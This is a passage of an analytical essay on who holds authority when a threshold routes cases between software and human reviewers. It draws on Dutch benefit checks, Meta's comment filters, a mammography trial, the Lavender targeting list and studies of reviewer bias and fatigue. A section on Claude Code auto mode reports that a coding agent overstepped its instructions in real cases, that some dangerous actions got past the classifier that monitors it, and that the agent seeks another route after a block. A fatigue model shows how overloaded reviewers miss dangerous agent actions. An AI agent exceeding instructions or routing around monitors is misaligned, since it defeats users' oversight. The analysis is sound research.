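An operations manager may have no real choice about where to set the threshold. If the payroll covers 1,000 reviews and a statute fixes how bad each kind of error is, the manager only has to calculate the threshold. It would be odd to say that whoever does this calculation has authority over thousands of claims.

But then somebody else made the choices that went into it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out a calculation of this kind for software that reads financial documents. It picks the threshold t that minimises

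E[loss on accepted documents + loss remaining after review + λ · cost of review],

where the first term applies to documents that the software handles alone and the other two to documents that people review. The chosen threshold must also satisfy a set of risk limits and keep the reviewed share below a maximum, B. The mathematics finds t once someone has supplied λ (the weight on review effort), the risk limits and B. The paper calls λ a policy trade-off. It also allows for the possibility that no threshold meets every limit, in which case the organisation should not let the system work autonomously under that policy. So even an owner with a fixed budget has one more option, which is not to automate.

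*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents a method that tests several deployment rules, approves those it finds to meet the organisation's quality standard, and selects the approved rule with the highest estimated automation rate. Someone has to set that standard. The method also favours more automation once the standard is met, whereas an office that valued human contact could reasonably prefer less. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which work humans should keep, treats thresholds as settings that an institution must own and document, and lets them vary with jurisdiction and appetite for risk.

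Sometimes the exact setting matters little. In all four worked examples in *When Not to Automate*, the deciding threshold could rise by at least 14% before the result changed. The outcome of a dispute over whether to use 0.10 or 0.11 may likewise make no difference if no claims score between the two.

Budgets and laws can therefore move the authority from the operations manager to senior management, or to a legislature, as happened with Dutch speeding fines. But if everyone who constrains the router counts as its owner, the thesis that the owner holds the authority is true by definition and therefore uninformative. A more useful question is who could have chosen each setting differently without anyone else's permission. In the benefits office, that might be the finance director for the budget, a minister for the error weights and an analyst for how to break ties.

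### Can authority belong to so many people that nobody has it?

Another worry is that software may end up deciding group C's claims without anyone on that list having chosen this. The finance director was thinking about salaries, the developers about which records they could get, and the supplier about its other customers. Bovens and Zouridis found something similar in the Dutch agencies. Ministers and politicians approved new regulations and spending on computers, but no one explicitly debated whether the whole transformation was desirable.

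However, a subordinate can have more real authority when several superiors share the gains from supervising him. In a simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, this happens because each superior has less reason to check his proposals. The result can reverse if the burden of checking rises very steeply with the amount one person does, because several people each doing a little can then supervise better than one. A threshold that needs approval from the policy, finance and IT departments might get three careful reviews, or it might get three signatures without careful review, in which case the analyst who proposed it has effectively set it.

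Routers can also concentrate choices that used to be scattered. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) describes automation as dividing a budget of human effort among cases, and points out that someone has to divide that effort even without an algorithm. In an office without a router, each caseworker does some of this by deciding which files deserve another hour. With a router, whoever sets it does much of this for everyone by choosing a single number. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) makes the broader point that computational systems let fewer people have larger effects on more lives.

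There may still be systems in which no person has the authority. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar holds that people have the power as long as the system remains under their effective control. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale they can't control, perhaps the system itself exercises power. An office that can quickly change the router's threshold has effective control, even if a machine learned the scores. It lacks that control if it bought a router it can neither inspect nor adjust, though the supplier might have it. The hardest case is a router that keeps resetting its own threshold as the queue changes, because people may be able to switch it off but not explain why it sent a given claim to software.

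### A sole authority, or a decision that needs its own justification?

The argument does not support the strong form of the thesis, that authority over these cases lies only in the router. Most claimants in the benefits office would get the same result from either decider, the predictor's designers can change more outcomes than the router's owner can, legislatures set many of the terms, and caseworkers decide the claims they read.

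The argument does support a weaker claim, that setting the router is a decision that needs its own justification, separate from any evidence that the software is accurate and the caseworkers are competent. When the office cuts reviews from 2,000 a month to 800, the software performs exactly as it did in testing, and caseworkers are as accurate as ever on each type of claim. An audit of either would find nothing wrong, yet there are 84 more wrong decisions every month. Only the new budget and the threshold that came with it explain the increase, so anyone defending the increase has to justify that budget and threshold.

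*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which takes its categories from Lazar's work, separates three things that such a defence might have to cover: who is entitled to exercise the power, how they exercise it and what they use it for. It illustrates the first with the question of why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set someone's bail conditions. Joe might set sensible conditions and still have no right to set them. Similarly, an analyst might choose the threshold that produces the fewest errors without being entitled to decide how many eligible families the office would wrongly refuse.

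## What happened when organisations set or moved such thresholds?

The Dutch tax authority was much like the imaginary benefits office. From 2013 to 2019, it used a learned model to choose which benefit applications caseworkers would check. Four other cases come from a social media company, a cancer-screening trial, an army and an AI company. Some are not strictly deferral, but in each, a cut-off on a machine's output affected which cases people looked at or how closely they looked.

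### Dutch benefit applications

Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, helps households pay for rent and childcare. Each month its software drafted decisions on new and changed applications, and a model scored each application from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain errors. The model used a few dozen indicators, such as income and the distance between home and childcare, and had learned their weights from applications that caseworkers had already found correct or incorrect. The software issued most decisions as drafted, but caseworkers checked the highest-scoring applications before Toeslagen paid the new amount.

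This counts as deferral, but the model estimated only one of the two things a routing score needs. Its risk score is a rough guide to the machine's expected loss, because software would otherwise approve the application as drafted. The model did not estimate whether a caseworker would do better.

Staffing largely set the cut-off. Ministerie van Financiën (2021), the Dutch finance ministry, told parliament that Toeslagen matched the number of checks to the caseworkers available, so when few were available, only the very riskiest applications were checked. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), records two other descriptions. An employee said the 100 highest-scoring childcare applications went to caseworkers. Toeslagen itself said caseworkers in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus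 the highest scores below it. All three descriptions could be true if caseworkers usually had time for about 100 applications and fewer than 100 scored above 0.8. But the three rules would pick different families in a month when many caseworkers were away.

The caseworkers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong. During the review, a new applicant could wait up to several months for a first payment, and an existing recipient went without the increase they had requested. If the documents went missing, even through the office's own fault, Toeslagen could wrongly cut the benefit. Selection for human review was therefore itself a burden on applicants, and a threshold that sends more cases to caseworkers does not always protect applicants better.

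That cost fell unevenly. The ministry acknowledged that low-income households, single parents and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications. It attributed this partly to people on low incomes receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias. One indicator raised an applicant's score if they were not Dutch. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, by which time it predicted very little. The data protection authority found that using it for childcare benefit had been unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million in total for the benefits office's breaches of data protection law (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

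The model was in use during the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded thousands of euros back from some of them. It is hard to say how much of that harm came from the cut-off, because the ministry also blamed a strict law under which a small mistake could mean a large repayment, and fraud investigators selected families by other methods too. Toeslagen stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the caseworkers to handle a growing pile of objections and complaints, in effect reducing the review budget for these checks to zero.

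The wider dispute continues. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that the regulator has serious doubts about the tax authority's other selection algorithms, and that the tax authority considers those doubts exaggerated. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) records that in February 2026 the regulator was assessing the tax authority's plan for testing these algorithms.

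### Comments from the Palestinian territories

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses classifiers that estimate how likely a comment is to break its rules on hostile speech. It normally hides a comment only when the estimate reaches 80%. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and soon afterwards to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. The Wall Street Journal reported these figures, and US senator Elizabeth Warren cited them in a letter to Meta that December.

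Meta's managers made the changes as temporary emergency measures. The opening of the Journal story *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Newley, 2023), posted by one of its reporters, describes them strengthening the filters a second time because hostile comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories. Muslim employees objected on an internal forum, and one wrote that Meta's words and actions seemed "completely opposed".

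Meta hid these comments without a human reviewing them first, so the setting is not a deferral threshold. It resembles the upper of the two moderation thresholds that Lykouris and Weng describe.

Each cut-off implies a weighting of errors. Suppose that hiding a harmless comment costs a, leaving a harmful one visible costs m, and the classifier's estimate p is accurate. Hiding the comment is the cheaper choice when

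(1 − p) · a < p · m,

so the best cut-off is a / (a + m).

| Cut-off | Implied cost of hiding a harmless comment, if missing a harmful one costs 1 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.33 |

Within two weeks, the threshold for hiding Palestinians' comments fell from 80% to 25%. The old threshold implied that wrongly hiding a comment was four times as bad as missing a harmful one, and the new one implied that it was a third as bad. Under the same classifier and written rules, a comment that scored 30% would stay visible if it came from Israel but be hidden if it came from the West Bank. If the classifier's estimates were accurate, three in four comments scoring exactly 25% would be harmless.

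A war may well justify some change in the threshold, since a threat left visible could do more harm than it would in peacetime. The separate threshold for Palestinians is harder to defend. A Meta spokesperson justified it by saying that more of the rule-breaking comments came from Palestinians, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. But a higher rate of abuse already puts more comments over the same threshold, and it does not change the harm done by either kind of error. Meta would have a better argument if the classifier scored abuse in Palestinian Arabic too low. That is possible, because Newley notes that Meta's tools had trouble with the dialect, but a classifier that misclassifies abuse in a dialect probably misclassifies harmless comments in it too.

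People outside Meta can't tell how many comments the change affected. Meta told Warren that in the nine days after 7 October it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic. It declined to break this down by language or market, according to The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024), and the total covers much more than hidden comments. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from over 60 countries but cautions that they are not necessarily representative.

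In a second letter in March, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders asked Meta to list every such threshold change in the past five years, with its location, dates, language, reason, level and the number of posts affected (Office of Elizabeth Warren, 2024). They complained that Meta had admitted lowering its confidence level in general but had not acknowledged the lower cut-off for Palestinians, which was 25% for comments in Arabic. They also pointed out that Meta had not been using its classifier for hostile Hebrew speech on Instagram, because it did not work well enough.

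Meta also lowered the cut-off on posts from both Israel and Gaza for a different classifier, which detects violent and graphic content. The Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta's content decisions, examined one of this classifier's removals in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision. The case concerned an Instagram video showing dead and injured people after a strike at or near the hospital. The board found that software had removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score. Meta restored the video with a warning screen only after the board took up the case.

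In the Dutch student-grant system, an objection brought a case to a human. That safeguard is lost when software also decides appeals. The Instagram case is weaker evidence about the threshold itself. The board thought the lower cut-off might have made the problem worse, but the classifier's confidence that the video broke the rules was high, so Instagram might have removed it under the old setting too. Meta had not restored its earlier thresholds by 11 December.

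In January 2025 Meta announced a change in the opposite direction. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, he said the trade-off was that Meta would catch less harmful content but remove fewer innocent people's posts.

### Swedish mammograms

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could identify scans that needed only one. Under the trial's protocol, the software graded each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans graded 1 to 9, and two read scans graded 10. The researchers fixed this rule in advance. The radiologists could see the software's assessment.

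A human still read every scan, so the threshold determined only which scans got a second opinion, and radiologists made the decisions. The trial was therefore closer to advice than to deferral, though its designers also had to ration expert attention.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, The Lancet) reports the full results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, defined as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. A rule that sent too many dangerous scans to a single reader should eventually produce more interval cancers.

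The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to reading by two radiologists without AI. HealthDay (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial's purpose was to show that the new arrangement was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening caught 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 ecancer report on the trial.

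The trial is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but it does not show that 10 was the best cut-off. In the AI group, radiologists had the software's help and most scans had one reader instead of two, so the help could have made up for some harm from losing the second reader. To find the best cut-off, researchers would have to compare several with the same software. A hospital can adopt this exact arrangement without knowing the best cut-off, but if it later moves the cut-off to save money, it can't rely on the trial's results.

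### The Lavender list

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, drew on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army's Lavender software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A high enough rating made someone a potential target for bombing. The number of people marked reached 37,000, a figure that UPI (2024) also reports. One officer told Abraham that the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold.

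It is unclear who set the threshold. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* cites sources who say that military officials significantly lowered the criteria for which targets the army could kill in their homes. This suggests that the decision belonged to senior officers.

A human had to approve each target. One source, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person, just long enough to check that the target was male. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had marked the person. At this rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the reported error rate as 10%, which would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked people if it held for the whole list.

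The army disputes much of this. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the army's statement that Lavender was not a list of operatives "eligible to attack". The Washington Times (2024) reports that the army also said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts, and according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems.

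Even on the officers' account, the software had no authority to order a strike. It used the cut-off to nominate people for human approval, so this was not deferral. The cut-off determined who became the subject of a human decision, whereas the threshold in the benefits office determines who does not get one. Lowering the cut-off would add names without adding officers, so each officer would have less time per name. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officers had formal authority over every strike but very little real authority if their account is right, while the army's analysts had both if the army is right.

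### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. It used to ask for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the actions.

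Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the user's project. A classifier checks everything else in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flags, reasoning about the action before deciding.

The cut-off depends partly on the wording of the classifier's instructions, which tell the filter to "err on the side of blocking", rather than on a number that someone can look up. Anthropic writes the standard rules, and users and their organisations can add exceptions or prohibitions. On its own, the filter wrongly stopped 8.5% of the actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, or from about 850 interruptions to 40. In return, Anthropic accepted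 a rise from 6.6% to 17% in the share of dangerous actions that got through, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

Users now see far fewer requests. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. Control returns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This is close to deferral, but a count of blocks triggers human review, rather than a comparison of the classifier's likely error with the user's.

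Anthropic tested auto mode before making it the default in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users were approving 97% of requests. In its main experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, the testers refused six that the classifier had allowed, and both missed the other 110. The benefits office had no paired results of this kind.

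The testers in the experiment were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and testing dangerous commands could not measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%), but users who choose different modes may also do different kinds of work.

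The right comparison also depends on the user. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips all permission requests, and for those users the classifier adds a check. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes.

### Records, measurements and disclosure

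These five cases are not a representative sample. Journalists, politicians or regulators publicised three of them because they suspected something had gone wrong, and the people responsible for the other two published their own results. The cases can't show how often thresholds cause harm, but they show how organisations differ in handling the decision.

| Case | Was the threshold a recorded decision? | Did anyone measure its effect before use? | Could people affected learn of it? |
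|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | Only in part, because the cut-off followed staffing | Staff tested the indicators' predictive value, but not the overall effect on applicants | Not from caseworkers, who did not know why they had a file |
| Meta | Yes, in internal documents | Meta has published no such measurement | Mainly through the press |
| Mammography | Yes, in the trial protocol | Yes, in a randomised trial before wider adoption | Yes, in published research |
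| Lavender | Unknown | The officers described a check on a sample, but the army disputes their account | No |
| Claude Code | Yes, in published rules and defaults | Yes, in the maker's own tests | Users could, but others whom an action might harm probably could not |

A written record does not guarantee that anyone can check the decision. Meta evidently had internal documents about its cut-offs, yet two senators could not get a list of them. The Dutch records were incomplete. The finance ministry gave parliament more than 70 documents, mostly work instructions and descriptions of sources, but could not promise there were no others. Toeslagen had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016, and it adopted the required data protection assessment only in March 2021, after it shut the model down.

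Most of these organisations measured something, but often not the errors that mattered to the people affected. Toeslagen evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it saved. The ministry later admitted that nobody had properly examined the model's purpose and output as a whole until late 2019. Meta's managers could see that hostile comments were still appearing, which showed that they had missed some harmful comments but not whether they had hidden harmless ones. According to Abraham, the army approved Lavender for wide use after officers checked a sample of several hundred people it had marked and found it about 90% accurate. If so, the army knew of the errors and accepted them.

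The mammography researchers measured both kinds of error. They had an advantage over the others because a missed cancer often becomes apparent within a few years, whatever the radiologist thought at the time. A wrongly hidden comment is usually discovered only if its author complains, and Office of Elizabeth Warren cites more than 300 cases in which Human Rights Watch found that users could not appeal a restriction on their accounts. A benefits office could come closer to measuring both kinds of error by having caseworkers check a random sample of applications at every score. Toeslagen checked some random applications over the years, but it used them to train the model.

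Disclosure is most useful when people can act on it. A Claude Code user who dislikes the new default can change it with a keystroke. A woman in the Swedish trial could read the rule afterwards but could not choher number of readers, and applicants in the Netherlands could neither read the rule nor choose how their cases were reviewed. Toeslagen later showed that it could have told them more. In 2021 it tested a replacement system on 500 rent benefit applications, in which caseworkers knew why the system had selected each application and told the applicant.

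## Does the router also shape what the reviewers decide?

The optimal deferral rule is based on the assumption that the human error rate on each kind of case is fixed. Under this assumption, caseworkers who get 12% of group D's claims wrong will keep doing so however many other claims they read that day and whatever those claims look like. If this is false, the router owner affects how caseworkers rule as well as which claims they see.

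The assumption fails only if the router changes how well people judge the same case. A change in reviewers' overall accuracy is not enough to show this, because the router may just be sending people the cases they are good at, as the rule specifies.

### Early experiments with deferred cases

Researchers used to test routers mostly on stored answers from people who had never worked with one. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment with live reviewers. The 198 online participants judged whether an animal appeared in photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, all of which a router had deferred. Some photographs came with no message, some with a note that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's prediction, and some with both the note and the prediction.

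Participants were right 58.4% of the time without a message and 61.9% with the deferral note alone. Bondi and colleagues think the note led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate. On photographs the AI got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. The researchers assigned the photographs to messages at random, so these differences come from the messages and not from how hard the photographs were.

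The same experiment shows that a past accuracy record can overstate how well people will judge deferred cases. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on the wider collection of photographs, far more often than the participants were on the deferred ones. The two groups were different people, but the gap is probably mainly due to the deferred photographs being much harder. An office that measures its caseworkers on ordinary claims could likewise overestimate their accuracy on deferred ones.

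A router can also give reviewers work that suits them. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) had 196 people each sort 20 distorted images into 16 types, such as bears and boats. People given images that a router had picked for humans were right 84.5% of the time if they knew about the router and 83.7% if they did not, compared with 67.1% for people given randomly chosen images. The AI would have scored only 60% on the images it passed on. Human and AI together scored 80.0%, above the 75.8% the AI scored alone. People given the router's images also enjoyed the task more and felt more confident in their ability.

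Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gain in accuracy to this confidence. But the groups saw different images, and the router had chosen ones that people tend to get right. That choice alone could explain most of the 17-point gain, and it could also explain the higher confidence. The study is good evidence that well-chosen deferral helps reviewers do well, but its result is compatible with a fixed human error rate.

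### The mix of cases

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) held the images constant and changed only the mix. They first tested one router of each design (a confidence cut-off, a comparison of machine and human, and joint training) to see what kind of queue routers produce.

All three routers deferred the rarer class too often. In one chest X-ray collection, 3.21% of training images showed a collapsed lung. When the routers could defer 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If the condition was equally rare in the test images, it made up roughly 12% to 16% of the reviewers' queue, and a radiologist would see it four or five times as often there as in the full collection.

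The imbalance can get much worse. The researchers removed most of one class's training examples from three other datasets, so the classifier had little chance to learn it. The class's share rose from about half to around 90% among deferred tweets with all three methods, and among deferred galaxy images with two of them. With the remaining method, its share of deferred galaxy images rose from about half to 67%.

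They then tested how a lopsided queue affects people's judgments. Each of 226 online participants classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, where non-smooth galaxies have visible structure such as spiral arms. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a queue that was 90%, 50% or 10% smooth, drawing the images for every queue from the same two pools. They told participants that an AI had deferred the images, but not what the mix was or whether their answers were right.

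| Smooth galaxies in the queue | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% | 72% | About 78% | 75% |
| 10% | 79% | About 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures follow from the overall averages. People did worst on whichever type was common. The difference between 72% and 79% was not significant on its own, but the other differences between queues were.

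The main effect of the queue's mix was not significant (p = 0.735), but the interaction between the mix and the type of galaxy was (p < 0.001). The main effect gives both types equal weight, so losses on the common type and gains on the rare type roughly cancel out. In a real queue, the common type counts for far more. When nine in ten images were of the type people judged badly, overall accuracy fell by about ten points.

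Most of that fall came from people judging the same kinds of image less accurately. If participants had kept the accuracy they showed in the balanced queue, they would have scored about 73% in the mostly smooth queue and 77% in the mostly non-smooth one. They actually scored 65% and 66%.

Pesenti and colleagues favour a "test-taker's effect" as the explanation for this pattern. A student who has answered B five times in a row may doubt the sixth B and choose something else, because they expect the right answers to be spread around. The accuracy figures fit this idea, since they imply that participants called only about 57% of galaxies smooth when 90% were. Psychologists might have expected the opposite pattern because of the prevalence effect, in which people miss a target, such as a weapon in luggage or a tumour on a mammogram, more often when it is rare.

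The researchers also looked at trials where people switched answers. In the lopsided queues, switches were less accurate after longer runs of identical answers, but the balanced queue showed no such decline. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because some decline would appear even if runs had no effect on anyone. In a mostly smooth queue, long runs are usually runs of "smooth", so a switch after one is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. Pesenti and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and do not regard it as conclusive.

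*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) did find the prevalence effect, with people missing fewer targets and raising more false alarms as targets became more common. It is unclear why the two studies' results differ, though what reviewers expect to find may be part of the reason.

Suppose nine in ten deferred benefit claims come from people who do not qualify. The test-taker's effect would lead caseworkers to grant too many of those claims, while the prevalence effect would lead them to refuse the few families who do qualify. Even an office that knows most of its deferred claims don't qualify would have to test its own staff to learn which error to correct for.

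### The number of cases

More reviews can also make each review worse. Suppose caseworkers decide n claims a month and have an error rate of h(n) on each. One more review then adds

h(n) + n · h′(n)

errors, where h′(n) is the rise in the error rate from one extra claim. The first term is the chance of getting the new claim wrong, and the second is the harm to all the others. The optimal rule leaves out the second term.

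In the benefits office, increasing reviews from 800 to 2,000 prevents 84 errors if caseworkers stay equally accurate. But if the same staff do the extra work and their error rate rises by more than 4.2 percentage points across the 2,000 claims, the office makes more errors than before. Even a two-point rise would add 16 wrong decisions in group D, whose claims caseworkers were already deciding.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this problem for a guard that either allows a coding agent's action or escalates it to a person. Turan wrote and labelled 125 possible actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. In the simulation, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

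r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard escalates everything |
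|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating a dangerous action never makes it more likely to get through, because the guard would otherwise have allowed it. But each escalation tires the reviewer, so a guard that escalates many harmless actions makes the reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous one later.

This is a model, not a human study. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. If reviewers tired slowly enough, escalating everything would be safest. The simulated reviewer never takes a break, which makes heavy escalation look worse. But it also starts out perfect, unlike real reviewers.

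Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues had already built fatigue into a router in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). Their simulated reviewer warms up before tiring. In one example, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and then declines towards 50%. Only deferred cases add to the reviewer's workload, so each deferral changes how accurate the reviewer will be on the next one. In this model, a reviewer who gets very few cases may do worse than one who gets a moderate number, because they never warm up.

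The evidence from real people is mixed. Accuracy in the galaxy experiment did not fall over three blocks of 50 images, so 150 quick judgements were apparently not enough to tire people. But Mou and colleagues found nine image annotators whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, though all nine had passed the attention checks.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved 27.9% of proposed changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share on which they requested revisions fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Prolific reviewers account for much of the rise in approvals, since the average rise per reviewer was only 6.1 percentage points. Reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which code they could trust. Approval rates alone can't separate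 these explanations, because they don't show whether the later approvals were mistakes.

### The router chooses its own evidence

If the benefits office retrains its router on last year's results, it has caseworkers' rulings only on the claims that the old router deferred. This is the problem of selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have a known answer. The Dutch benefits model had a version of this problem because it learned from applications that caseworkers had checked.

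The danger is greatest when a router learns as it goes. Saketos and colleagues compare two ways for a router to estimate how often the machine is right at each level of confidence. A greedy router uses the average of the results so far, while a cautious router uses a lower estimate that starts at zero and rises only as evidence builds up.

Suppose the software is right on 70% of a certain type of claim, and the office wants people to review any type on which it is right less than 75% of the time. There is a 34% chance that the software gets the first three reviewed claims right. The greedy router then puts its accuracy at 100% and stops deferring these claims, so the mistake persists. After n correct answers and no errors, the cautious router's estimate is

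e^(−φ/n), with φ = ln T + ln ln T,

where T is the number of cases in the planning period. If T is 100,000, the estimate is about 1% after three correct answers and 87% after 100. The cautious router therefore keeps deferring for long enough to discover most problems.

Saketos and colleagues simulated both routers on several sets of questions. In one set of 100 runs on maths problems, the greedy router deferred between 15% and 31% of questions, depending on its early luck. Its extra loss compared with the best possible policy ranged from 11 to 10,658, where a wrong machine answer counts as a loss of 1. Runs that deferred less tended to have higher losses. The extra loss averaged about 1,141 for the greedy router and 299 for the cautious one. An organisation would have had trouble noticing a bad run while it was happening, because nobody was checking the wrong answers.

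Less human review also means slower learning. When the researchers raised the penalty for keeping cases waiting, completed reviews fell from about 25,000 to 11,000 out of 50,000 cases. Similarly, an office that cuts its review budget loses some of the evidence it needs to judge whether the cut was a mistake.

These simulations assume that experts always label cases correctly. Real reviewers make errors that may depend on the queue. In the mostly smooth galaxy queue, a machine that classified every smooth galaxy correctly would agree with reviewers on only 62% of them. If developers treated the reviewers' answers as the truth, the machine would look unreliable on smooth galaxies. The next router might then keep deferring them, and the queue would stay mostly smooth. Neither study tested this whole loop, but it follows if each study's findings about its part are correct.

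Evidence about the reviewers is also limited to the cases the router sends them. Mou and colleagues point out that a router that has stopped deferring to a tired expert can't detect when that expert recovers, and they suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that records of a reviewer's accuracy could be used to monitor individual workers.

### How independent are the reviewers?

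A fixed human error rate is a reasonable approximation when a router changes only slightly, since reviewers will see much the same queue. It is least reliable after a large change in the mix or number of cases, which is also when an owner most needs a forecast. It is unclear how large the problem is in professional work, because the clearest results come from online participants who spent a few minutes on unfamiliar images. Experienced caseworkers might be steadier, or they might have stronger habits.

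Better routing methods alone do not remove the difficulty. Mou and colleagues replayed the recorded answers of three real annotators and found that a router that tracked changes in their accuracy beat a standard one by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could have been chance. But recorded answers stay the same whatever queue the router creates, so an office has to try a new setting with its caseworkers to learn how it affects them.

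The earlier estimate that between 428 and 1,132 outcomes depend on who decides may also understate the router owner's influence, because it leaves out people whose claim goes to a caseworker under both settings but gets a different ruling under each.

When an organisation says that its reviewers decide independently, it may mean that nobody tells them how to rule on a case. That can be true of the benefits office. The galaxy experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that the reviewers' rulings do not depend on how the office has set the router. Participants in the experiment were free to give either answer and had a financial reason to be accurate, yet the mix of other images changed how often they were right.

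Agreement between two reviewers does not necessarily make a ruling more reliable. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found that combining several people's judgements reduced errors in most conditions. But in one condition where only 10% of cases were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and adding more people did not help. If a queue contains mostly one kind of case, that imbalance may lead both caseworkers to make the same mistake.

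The router's influence has limits. Even in the mostly smooth queue, participants classified most of the smooth galaxies correctly. Reviewers who understand how a queue was selected may also be able to adjust for it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that deferred cases may come mostly from one class, but they did not test whether a warning helps.

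## How much can control of the rule guarantee about a single case?

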